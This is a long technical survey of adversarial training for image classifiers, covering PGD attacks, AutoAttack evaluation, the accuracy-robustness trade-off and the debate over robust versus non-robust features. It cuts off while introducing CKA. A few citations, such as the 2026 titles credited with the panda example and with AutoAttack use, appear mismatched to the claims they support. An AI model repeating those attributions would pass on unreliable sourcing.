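# How adversarial training changes learned features: similarity between networks, likeness to human perception, and the cost in accuracy

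## What adversarial training is and how learned features are examined

Adversarial training is a way to train a neural network to keep its answer when someone slightly alters the input to cause an error. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, networks that take the pixel values of a picture and return one label from a fixed list. Researchers usually test it on CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in a thousand classes. The method lowers the error rate under attack, and it also seems to change which patterns in a picture a network relies on. Since 2018, researchers have disagreed about whether separately trained networks come to rely on the same patterns, whether people use those patterns too, and how much the change reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures.

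### Adversarial examples

A deep network computes its answer in layers. Each layer uses adjustable weights to combine numbers from earlier layers into new ones, and the last layer gives one score per class. The class with the highest score becomes the label. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

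Networks trained this way cope well with random noise. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, notes that it takes a lot of noise to fool most networks. But a tiny change can fool them if it is chosen for that purpose. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the name "adversarial example" for an image with an imperceptible, non-random alteration that changes the network's prediction. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with two pictures of a panda that look identical to a person, only one of which the network labels correctly.

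The two facts are compatible because of how a classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, one for each label. From a typical photograph, the border of its region is far away in almost every direction but very close in a few. Random noise hardly ever points in one of those few directions, but an attacker can compute one. The 2013 work also found that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, even one trained on a different set of images. So separately trained networks have something in common even without adversarial training.

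### The training objective and how an attack solves it

The obvious remedy is to put adversarial examples into the training data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this with a fast, one-step attack: compute how the loss would respond to a small rise in each pixel value, then move every value by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea the form that most later work uses:

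$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

Here *xᵢ* is one of *n* training images, *yᵢ* is its correct label, θ is the network's weights, and *L* is the loss. The alteration to that image is δᵢ, and *S* is the set of alterations the attacker may use. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted alteration that makes the loss as large as possible for the current weights. The outer part is training, which chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average over the data. Ordinary training is the special case in which *S* contains only the zero alteration.

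Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD. (In an attack the procedure climbs the loss, despite the name.) For a single image *x* with label *y*, the step from version *t* of the altered image to the next has the form

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\right)$$

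The attack begins at a random point within the permitted distance of the original image. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign for each pixel value, and moves each value by a fixed step α in that direction. The projection Π then moves any value outside the permitted range back to the edge of that range. The attack repeats the gradient step and projection several times.

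For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel value to move by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and used seven steps of size 2. A pixel value of 100 may therefore end anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 95 and the gradient is positive at every step, six steps raise it to 107, the seventh raises it to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. All the other values are adjusted in the same way at the same time, and the network is then trained on the resulting image with its original label. Each weight update requires seven extra gradient computations, so the method takes several times as much computation as ordinary training.

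This recipe assumes that updating the weights on the attacked image reduces the worst-case loss, and that PGD comes close to finding the worst case. By Danskin's theorem, a classical result, the first assumption holds if the attack finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in training. To test the second assumption, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images. They found many separate peaks of very similar height, and conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The strength of the attack used in training also matters a lot. When they trained with the one-step attack at the larger budgets, the network overfitted to the narrow set of alterations that attack produces, and PGD attacks still succeeded against it.

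### Budgets, clean accuracy and robust accuracy

The size of *S* is the perturbation budget, written ε, and its meaning depends on how distance is measured. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no single pixel value may change by more than ε. The usual budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Under the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed ε, so an attacker can spread the change evenly or concentrate it in one place. Experiments on ImageNet use ℓ2 budgets of up to 3. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, and a budget of 3 spread evenly over them changes each by about 2/255. The same budget would also allow an attacker to change nine values from 0 to 1.

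These norms are used for convenience. People also overlook many changes that a small ε does not allow, such as a slight rotation of the whole picture, and training a network against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes does not directly cover those.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack within the budget, and the measured value depends on the attack used. The main CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, since a stronger attack might cause more errors.

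The bound can be very loose. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed much of this looseness to PGD itself. Its fixed step size suits some networks and not others. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of PGD's usual loss, the cross-entropy, rounds to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any prediction, so a network can look robust merely because its scores are large. One CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% clean accuracy appeared to keep 79.7% accuracy under an improved PGD that still used the cross-entropy, but kept only 40.2% against a wider set of attacks.

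That wider set is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built from four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that makes the network predict a different class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, so it still works when gradients are flat. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The settings are the same for every network, so researchers are not tempted to tune an attack badly against their own defence.

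Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases the difference exceeded ten percentage points. The figure for a network from Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, while that for one rival defence fell from 31.4% to zero. AutoAttack is still commonly used. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) relies on it, citing its fixed settings, automatic checks and variety of attacks. Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimum test, and passing it does not prove that a network can resist attacks that nobody has tried.

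In this literature, a "robust network" is one that went through adversarial training, and it can still misclassify most attacked images. In Croce and Hein's evaluation, the ImageNet network trained against ℓ∞ attacks classified 63.4% of clean images correctly, but only 27.6% under attack at 4/255.

### Representations and the two senses of "feature"

To compare what networks have learned, researchers record the activations inside them. Recording the *D* neurons in one layer for *N* images gives a table with *N* rows and *D* columns, called the representation of those images at that layer. Researchers often use the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores, because everything the network uses to choose a label passes through it. They give two networks the same images and measure how similar the resulting tables are. A sensible measure ignores the order of the columns, since the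 numbering of neurons is arbitrary.

The tables are likely to differ because training starts from randomly chosen weights, called a random initialisation, and large networks have far more weights than they need to fit their training images. Many settings of the weights fit equally well, and the starting weights affect which setting training reaches. *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) gives an idealised case in which one network has a neuron that detects cat ears and another has one that detects cat tails. Most photographs of cats show both, so the two networks would label nearly the same test images correctly, and comparing their accuracy would not reveal that they detect different features.

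*Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) compared 69 architectures (layouts of a network's layers) by how well adversarial examples made for one fool another. On that measure, changing a network's random initial weights made less difference than changing its architecture.

The word "feature" has two meanings in this research. It can mean a pattern in the input that helps to predict the label, such as the ears and tails, or a faint texture that no person would notice. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses this meaning to separate robust features, which still predict the label under attack, from non-robust features, which an attacker can reverse within the budget. "Feature" can also mean a direction in a network's activations, which is a weighted combination of neurons that goes up when a property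 is present. Researchers speak of directions because *Intriguing properties of neural networks* cast doubt on the idea that each neuron stands for one property. They can look for a direction with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a layer's activations as its input. The forum post *Analysing adversarial attacks with linear probing* describes probes that pick out simple concepts such as colour at every layer of a classifier.

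Confusing the two senses leads to wrong conclusions. The ear neuron and the tail neuron rise and fall together across ordinary photographs, so comparing activations will make the two networks look alike, even though the neurons depend on entirely different input patterns. Avoiding this mistake requires images in which ears appear without tails or tails without ears.

### Model metamers

One way to obtain such images is to let the network's own activations determine what goes into them. In the study of colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look the same to a person. A model metamer is the counterpart for a network: an image that differs from a given photograph yet produces almost the same activations at a chosen layer. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, make one as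 follows. They record the activations *A* that a photograph evokes at the chosen layer. They then take an image of random noise, with activations *A′*, and change its pixels by gradient descent so as to shrink

$$\frac{\lVert A - A' \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}$$

The network's weights stay fixed while the image changes. After 24,000 steps, the researchers check that the match is clearly better than chance, judged against a million random pairs of training images, and that the network gives the metamer the same label as the photograph. In the networks they studied, a match at one layer carries over to all later ones, because those layers receive input only through the matched layer.

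The network ignores any remaining differences between the metamer and the photograph, at least from that layer on. If a person can still tell what the metamer shows, the network has discarded only information that the person doesn't need either. If the person sees noise, the network is treating two images as the same that look different to people. Giving the metamer to a second network instead of a person indicates how far the two networks ignore the same changes. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues call this shared invariance in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022).

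A variant starts from a photograph of a different class instead of noise. In Jones's example, the starting image is a toucan and the target is a cat. If the network depends on tails alone, the procedure will give the toucan a cat's tail but not a cat's ears, since adding ears would bring the activations no closer to the target. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, use this variant under the name "inverted image" and note that the results are a kind of model metamer.

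One limitation of the method is that gradient descent finds only one of the many images that would match the target activations, and that image may not be typical. Some researchers add a term that rewards natural-looking images, but Feather and colleagues leave it out of their main procedure because it can hide the discrepancies they are looking for. Recognisable metamers also don't show that a network can recognise anything, because a network that simply copied its input from layer to layer would have perfectly recognisable metamers too.

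Adversarial examples show that a network can be sensitive to changes that people ignore, while unrecognisable metamers show that it can also be insensitive to changes that people notice. Adversarial training penalises only the first fault. Its min-max objective does not require the second to shrink, so experiments are needed to show whether it does.

### The three claims

Two of the claims go back to Tsipras and colleagues. Several groups, including Mądry's, had already noticed that adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. This seemed to conflict with a popular view of the method as the best possible form of data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of training images to improve a network. Tsipras and colleagues argued that the loss might be unavoidable, and proved that it is for one simple artificial dataset. The claim about accuracy therefore has a weak form,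 that existing methods lower it, and a strong form, that any method must.

Tsipras and colleagues' second claim was that robust networks learn representations closer to human perception. They reasoned that people do not react to tiny changes in pixel values, and adversarial training makes a network stop reacting to them too, so the network should end up closer to human vision. This argument is suggestive at best, because it covers one small family of changes and not how the network responds to all the others. They therefore backed the claim with images.

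The claim about convergence came four years later, in *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022). An older conjecture, the universality hypothesis, held that all networks trained for a given task learn similar features. Jones and colleagues modified it, proposing that this happens under a sufficiently strong constraint such as robustness, whatever the architecture or initialisation. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon had proposed a similar idea in *Uncovering Universal Features* (2021), suggesting that the features of one slightly robust network might help explain those of every non-robust network trained on the same data. Convergence would not by itself make the features human, since networks could all learn patterns that no person uses. It would still be very useful to anyone studying how networks work, because findings from one robust network would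 then apply to the others.

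## Theory and dataset experiments on robust and non-robust features

Tsipras and colleagues proved that making a classifier robust lowers its accuracy on an artificial dataset simple enough to analyse by hand. The dataset also shows how adversarial training can change the features a classifier uses, and it led to experiments that tried to separate robust from non-robust features in real images.

### A dataset on which no classifier is both very accurate and robust

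Each example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and *d* + 1 numbers that stand in for pixel values:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

The coordinate *x₁* equals the label with probability *p*, say 0.95. Each of the other *d* coordinates is weak: it is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, whose mean is a small distance η from zero, on the same side as the label. With *d* = 10,000 and η = 3/√*d* = 0.03, the sign of each weak coordinate matches the label only 51.2% of the time.

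The average of all the weak coordinates predicts the label better than *x₁* does. Most of the noise cancels, which leaves an average centred 0.03 from zero with a standard deviation of 1/√*d* = 0.01. The average has the wrong sign only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens about 0.1% of the time. A classifier that outputs the sign of the average therefore has a clean accuracy of about 99.9%, against 95% for one that outputs *x₁*.

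An attacker who can move every coordinate by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift each weak coordinate that far away from the label. This puts their average three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and the averaging classifier's accuracy drops to about 0.1%. The shift is tiny compared with the noise in any one coordinate. It is also much too small to change the sign of *x₁*, so the classifier that uses only *x₁* keeps its 95% accuracy.

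No cleverer combination of the coordinates escapes the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy, against an ℓ∞ attacker with ε of at least 2η, of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For *p* = 0.95 the fraction equals 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy (δ = 0.01) can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, and the classifier that uses only *x₁* reaches it.

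The proof depends on a disguise. Take an example with label +1 and *x₁* = +1. After the attack, its weak coordinates have exactly the distribution that belongs to label −1, so it looks just like an unaltered example with label −1 whose *x₁* happens to be wrong. To classify the attacked example correctly, a classifier has to answer +1, and that answer is an error on the unaltered one. Write *e*-agree for the classifier's error rate on clean examples whose *x₁* agrees with the label, and *e*-conflict for its error rate on the rest. Then

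$$\text{clean error}=p\,e_{\text{agree}}+(1-p)\,e_{\text{conflict}}$$

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\; p\,e_{\text{conflict}}+(1-p)\,e_{\text{agree}}$$

The attack multiplies the coefficient of *e*-conflict by *p*/(1 − *p*) and shrinks the coefficient of *e*-agree, which gives the bound. Intuitively, a very accurate classifier has to follow the weak coordinates whenever they conflict with *x₁*, and the attacker can create that conflict at will.

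Collecting more data would not help, because the theorem holds even for a classifier that knows the distribution perfectly. It does require that *p* be less than 1 and that there be no other robust way to predict the label. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledged that this means assuming no classifier is both robust and very accurate, which human vision seems to contradict for photographs. They answered that people score below networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use brittle features that people ignore. The theorem shows that robustness can require a loss of accuracy, but whether it does for photographs has to be measured.

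### What adversarial training does to the weak coordinates

The same work derived the classifier that each kind of training produces on this dataset, using a support vector machine, a linear classifier that multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. When η is at least 4/√*d* and *p* is at most 0.975, standard training produces a classifier with more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training produces a classifier that gives every weak coordinate a weight of zero, and its accuracy is *p* with or without an attack.

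Giving a weak coordinate a weight *w* raises the average score for the correct label by η*w*, but lets the attacker lower that score by ε*w*. Since ε is at least twice η, the coordinate does more harm than good. A coordinate is therefore worth weighting only if its correlation with the label is large enough compared with the attacker's budget ε.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar threshold in real images when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The standard classifier put weight even on pixels that barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored every pixel whose correlation was below a certain level. They then discarded the weakly correlated pixels and trained a standard classifier on the rest. When few enough pixels remained, this classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one.

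The threshold need not be so sharp. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, analysed two classes with Gaussian distributions centred at μ and −μ, which share a covariance matrix Σ that describes how much the data vary in each direction. The best classifier gives the coordinates the weights Σ⁻¹μ, so it relies most on directions in which the data vary least. For small ℓ2 budgets, adversarial training leaves the estimate of μ unchanged and replaces Σ with

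$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

where λ falls as the budget grows and *I* is the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. Take two directions in which the class centres are equally far apart, with variances of 0.01 and 1. Standard training weights them 100 to 1. If 1/λ is 0.1, the formula turns the variances into about 0.14 and 1.19, and the ratio of the weights falls to roughly 9 to 1. The classifier still uses the sensitive direction, only much less.

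Ilyas and colleagues also described a dataset on which adversarial training does not reduce accuracy. Standard training on it finds a perfectly accurate boundary that an attacker can easily cross, while adversarial training finds an equally accurate one that is also perfectly robust. So a dataset can contain non-robust features without creating a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The trade-off arises only when the robust features are not enough to determine the label.

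### Defining useful and robust features

In a deep network the features are not single pixels, so nobody can remove the non-robust ones by deleting coordinates. Ilyas and colleagues therefore began with a general definition. A feature is any function *f* that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, the feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

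$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\right]\ge\rho\quad\text{for some }\rho>0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation remains positive when an attacker picks the worst permitted alteration of every input:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\,y\cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right]\ge\gamma\quad\text{for some }\gamma>0$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second for every γ, including zero.

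In the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues with *p* = 0.95, the coordinate *x₁* has a usefulness of 0.90, and an attack of size 0.06 lowers it only to 0.84. The average of the weak coordinates, after scaling, has a usefulness of 0.95, but the same attack reverses it to −0.95. Standard training does not favor *x₁* because its loss depends only on the values without an attack, whereas the loss in adversarial training depends on the values under attack.

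### Training on images rebuilt from a robust network

To find out whether photographs contain both kinds of feature, Ilyas and colleagues tried to build a version of CIFAR-10 that contained only robust ones. They trained a robust network with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For each training image, they then made a model metamer for that network's penultimate layer, starting from a different, randomly chosen image and altering it over 1,000 steps. They gave the new image the original's label. Since the starting image had nothing to do with that label, patterns left over from it should not help predict the label, and only the features used by the robust network should still do so.

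They then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the standard way, without attacks, and tested it on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set. As a control, they rebuilt the images with a standard network instead. The robust accuracies below are for ℓ2 attacks.

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
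| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt with a robust network | Standard | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt with a standard network | Standard | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Standard training on images rebuilt with the robust network produced a fairly robust classifier, while the control gave almost no robustness. Networks with other architectures gave the same results, so the rebuilt images do not simply encode the weights of the network used to make them.

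Still, at ε = 0.5 the new network had less than a third of the robust accuracy of the network that supplied its features. Ilyas and colleagues traced part of the loss to overfitting and part to differences between rebuilt and ordinary images. At ε = 0.25, robust accuracy was 77% on the rebuilt training images, 62% on new images rebuilt the same way and 48% on the ordinary test set.

### Training on adversarial images with the attacker's label

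Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether non-robust features alone can support classification. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image, again within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, until a standard network predicted a chosen target class, then labelled the image with that class. In one version of the dataset, they picked the target at random. In the other, they always used the next class in the list, so every cat, for example, was labelled "deer". To a person, the images in both versions look like normal photographs with the wrong labels.

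A network trained on the random-target images reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, and one trained on the next-class images reached 43.7%. Guessing would give 10%. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine kinds of animal, the accuracies were 87.9% and 64.4%.

The next-class version is more informative because the two kinds of feature predict different labels for the test images. A network that learned from the visible content of the training images would label test cats "deer". The trained network gave this shifted label to only 16.2% of test images and the true label to 43.7%. Ilyas and colleagues then built a dataset the same way but by attacking a robust network. A new network trained on it gave the true label to 5.8% of test images and the shifted label to 65.5%. The alterations that a standard network is sensitive to therefore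 contain information about the target class that a new network can learn and apply to unaltered photographs, and the alterations found with a robust network contain much less of it.

### Leakage and distillation

An attack might also insert faint traces of robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy on the random-target data. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied with an example in which a feature equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can change it by 0.1. Because the targets are random, the feature is at first uncorrelated with the new labels, but the attack then pushes it slightly towards each target. This creates a small correlation that a network can learn, even though the feature is robust.

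Engstrom and colleagues replied that the next-class dataset controls for this. In that dataset, the robust features are initially correlated with the wrong answer, and a small perturbation cannot reverse that correlation. The reply holds for the 43.7% result, because leaked robust features could only have lowered it. The higher figures for random targets are less reliable measures of what non-robust features can do.

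In the same discussion, Eric Wallace suggested that the new network might be a distilled copy of the old one, having learned the old network's responses through its mistakes. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the new network learns the old one's features, but argued that this supports their claim, because copying those features would not have produced a network that works on real images unless the features predicted those images' labels. The reply convincingly shows that the features are useful. However, both dataset experiments train the new network on images made from the features of one earlier network. Their success proves that the new network can learn those features, but not that it would have learned them from ordinary photographs.

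### Adversarial examples that contain no useful feature

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that work on one network and almost nowhere else. He trained a target network and ten others of the same architecture from different random initialisations. His attack altered an image so that the target network would predict the wrong class while the other ten kept predicting the right one. In place of the usual loss, each step reduced

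$$L(f,\,x,\,y_{\text{target}})+\mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i,\,x,\,y)\right]$$

where *f* is the target network, the *fᵢ* are the ten others and *y* is the correct label. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an ordinary PGD attack fooled the target network 99.6% of the time and transferred to a newly trained network 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran's attack fooled the target almost as often, at 98.6%, but transferred only 0.8% of the time.

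He then repeated the next-class experiment with these images. The new network classified only 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly and gave the shifted label to 75.9%, so it had learned nothing useful about the target classes from the alterations. In the debate's terms, these adversarial examples are bugs, meaning faults of one network that do not reflect any pattern in the data.

Nakkiran also showed that a network can become vulnerable to adversarial changes even when its training data seems to have no non-robust features. The images are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear rule is robust to any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. But after a deep network had trained long enough to memorise the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its prediction on almost every test image. The same network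 was robust after one pass through the data, so the weakness came from overfitting.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing the bugs would therefore not be enough to eliminate them. They added that Nakkiran's result supports a link between features and transfer, because networks did not learn useful features from the attacks that failed to transfer. This agrees with an earlier comparison by Ilyas and colleagues, who trained five architectures on the next-class images. The architectures that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

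Both replies hold, but Nakkiran's data weaken a further claim, that standard networks prefer non-robust features to robust ones, because the preference depends on the attack that produced the images. When he repeated the next-class experiment with ordinary PGD and the ℓ∞ budget, the new network gave the true label to 23.7% of test images and the shifted label to 40.4%. With an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, it gave the true label to 33.2% and the shifted label to 27.3%.

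He also objected to the definition. Given any robust feature, one can construct a function that agrees with it on every real image but changes sign when the image is altered very slightly. This function counts as a useful, non-robust feature under the definition, so every dataset has such features. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their framework admits similar contrived cases, in which a useful robust feature is mixed with a useless fragile one. They argued that the next-class experiment rules out such mixtures as an explanation, because an attack on one would flip only the useless part, and a network trained on the result would learn to associate the robust part with the wrong label. This argument defends the experiment, but the definition is still too loose to count the non-robust features in a dataset or to predict which of them a network will learn.

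*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still distinguishes between the two kinds of adversarial example. It uses the term "adversarial bugs" only for examples that do not directly rely on non-robust features, and describes them as blind spots of one particular set of weights.

### Non-robust features outside supervised training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned whether non-robust features are truly useful. They argued that a useful feature should help under many kinds of training, including kinds that use no labels. So they rebuilt CIFAR-10 images with robust and with standard networks, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and trained new networks on them in four ways: ordinary supervised training; contrastive learning, in which a network learns to represent two altered copies of an image alike; masked image modelling, in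 which it fills in hidden patches; and diffusion, in which it removes added noise. They then fitted a linear probe to each network's representation and divided the probe's accuracy by that of a probe on a network trained on the original images.

On this relative scale, the lowest of the four scores was 0.79 for images rebuilt with a robust network and 0.31 for images rebuilt with a standard one. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, the lowest score for images rebuilt with a robust network was 0.67. Images rebuilt with a standard network scored 0.65 under supervised training, but only 0.07 under contrastive learning and 0.14 under diffusion. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one type of training.

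However, the experiment's design makes low scores likely. An image rebuilt with a standard network still looks mostly like the unrelated photograph the procedure started from, and the pattern that matches its label is too faint to see. Training without labels does little to make a network keep this pattern, because the pattern hardly helps it fill in patches or remove noise. The low scores therefore show that non-robust features matter little for describing an image. They do not contradict the finding that these features predict labels on unaltered photographs, which is all the definition of usefulness requires.

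Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred well between three different architectures when all had supervised training, but poorly between networks with the same architecture and different types of training. What standard networks have in common therefore depends heavily on the task they learn and less on their architecture.

Li and colleagues also used AutoAttack to retest the claim that robust features alone produce robust networks. A network trained in the standard way on images rebuilt with an ℓ2-robust network had 18.9% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. This is slightly below the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues had reported with PGD, so the original result was not due to a weak attack. However, the robustness was modest and did not extend to other types of training. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the least robust of the four types had 0.23% robust accuracy with images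 from a supervised robust network. Li and colleagues inferred that vulnerability comes from the model as well as from the data. Adversarial training evidently changes a network's weights in ways that training on the rebuilt images does not reproduce.

### Feature purification

In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) attributed part of a network's adversarial vulnerability to "small dense mixtures" that accumulate in its hidden weights during standard training. A neuron that mainly detects one pattern also picks up tiny amounts of many others. Adversarial training removes these mixtures and leaves purer weights.

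A hypothetical example shows why such mixtures do little harm until someone attacks. Suppose there are 10,000 possible patterns, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and a neuron has an unwanted weight of 0.01 on each. If an ordinary image contains ten of them at full strength, they shift the neuron's input by at most 0.1. An attacker can instead add 0.005 of every pattern. This change has an ℓ2 length of only 0.5, half that of a single pattern, but its contributions add up to shift the neuron's input by 0.5.

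This explanation holds only if each image contains just a few of the possible patterns. If ordinary images contained thousands, the mixture would already disturb the network's outputs on clean images, and standard training would tend to remove it.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved that standard training can leave a neural network with ReLU activation, in which each neuron outputs zero when its input is negative, vulnerable to alterations of a certain size, while adversarial training makes it robust to every alteration of that size. The robustness result holds even if training uses a simple gradient-based attack that may not find the worst alteration. For deep networks in practice, Mądry and colleagues could support the use of such an attack only with experiments. The proof covers a simplified setting, and Allen-Zhu and Li presented the mixtures as only one cause of adversarial examples.

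In the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training makes a classifier stop using accurate features and rely on a less accurate one. Purification instead keeps a neuron's main pattern and removes contamination that contributed little to the neuron's output on clean images, so it gives no reason to expect a large loss of accuracy. Both could occur in the same network, and neither theory predicts in what proportions.

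### Fewer usable features and the same features

Of the three claims about adversarial training, this theory bears most directly on the one about accuracy, which it proves for one constructed dataset. Likeness to human perception is mainly an assumption, built into a limit on perturbation size that allows only changes people overlook. Ilyas and colleagues described adversarial training as a way to impose a human preference on what a network learns, and in their Gaussian model it also aligns the gradient more closely with the direction from one class to the other. But a robust feature may not be one that people would consider meaningful. If most cat photographs in a dataset had a bright red dot in one corner, the dot would predict the label and survive an attack of 8/255 per pixel, but no person would call it a feature of cats.

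None of the results above proves that robust networks trained from different initialisations come to share a representation. In the linear problem of Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training reaches the same classifier from every initialisation, but this is also true of standard training, because each loss has a single minimum. That uniqueness comes from the linear classifier and its loss, and it is not guaranteed for deep networks.

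Adversarial training can reduce the number of usable features without determining which of them a classifier uses. If the dataset above had a second strong coordinate that was always identical to *x₁*, as if every cat photograph that showed the ears also showed the tail, adversarial training would still remove the weak coordinates, leaving two usable features. A classifier could then put all its weight on *x₁*, all on the copy, or some on each, with the same predictions and the same robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack. The support vector machine would split the weight evenly only because its loss includes a penalty on squared weights.

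Having fewer features to choose from would still make overlap more likely. If two networks each picked five features at random from 1,000, they would share 0.025 on average, compared with 2.5 if they each picked five from ten. But standard networks do not pick at random. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples transfer because separately trained standard networks learn similar non-robust features. In Nakkiran's tests, ordinary PGD attacks transferred to a new network 52% of the time under the ℓ∞ budget and 82% under the ℓ2 budget. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, adversarial training removes features that the networks already had in common, which could make them less alike.

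Suppressing bugs, by contrast, should make separately trained networks more similar. An attack that works on one network but fails on others of the same design exploits a bug peculiar to that network. Adversarial training should suppress these bugs too, because it penalises any alteration that raises the loss, whether or not it corresponds to a feature of the data. The net effect on similarity depends on how many non-robust features and bugs a standard network contains, and on whether robust networks learn the same features from those that remain.

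## Comparing the internal representations of separately trained networks

Adversarial training can make separately trained networks look either more or less similar overall, depending on the score and the images used to compare their representations. With the most common score and ordinary photographs, two standard networks can look almost identical, and adversarial training lowers the score slightly. When model metamers replace the photographs, standard networks score much lower, and adversarial training raises the score steeply.

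### Linear CKA

The usual score is linear centered kernel alignment, or linear CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Let *A* be the representation of *N* images in one network and *B* the representation of the same images in another, with one row per image and one column per neuron. Subtract its mean from every column, so that each neuron averages zero over the images. Then

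$$\text{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{\lVert A^{\top}B\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A^{\top}A\rVert_F\,\lVert B^{\top}B\rVert_F}$$

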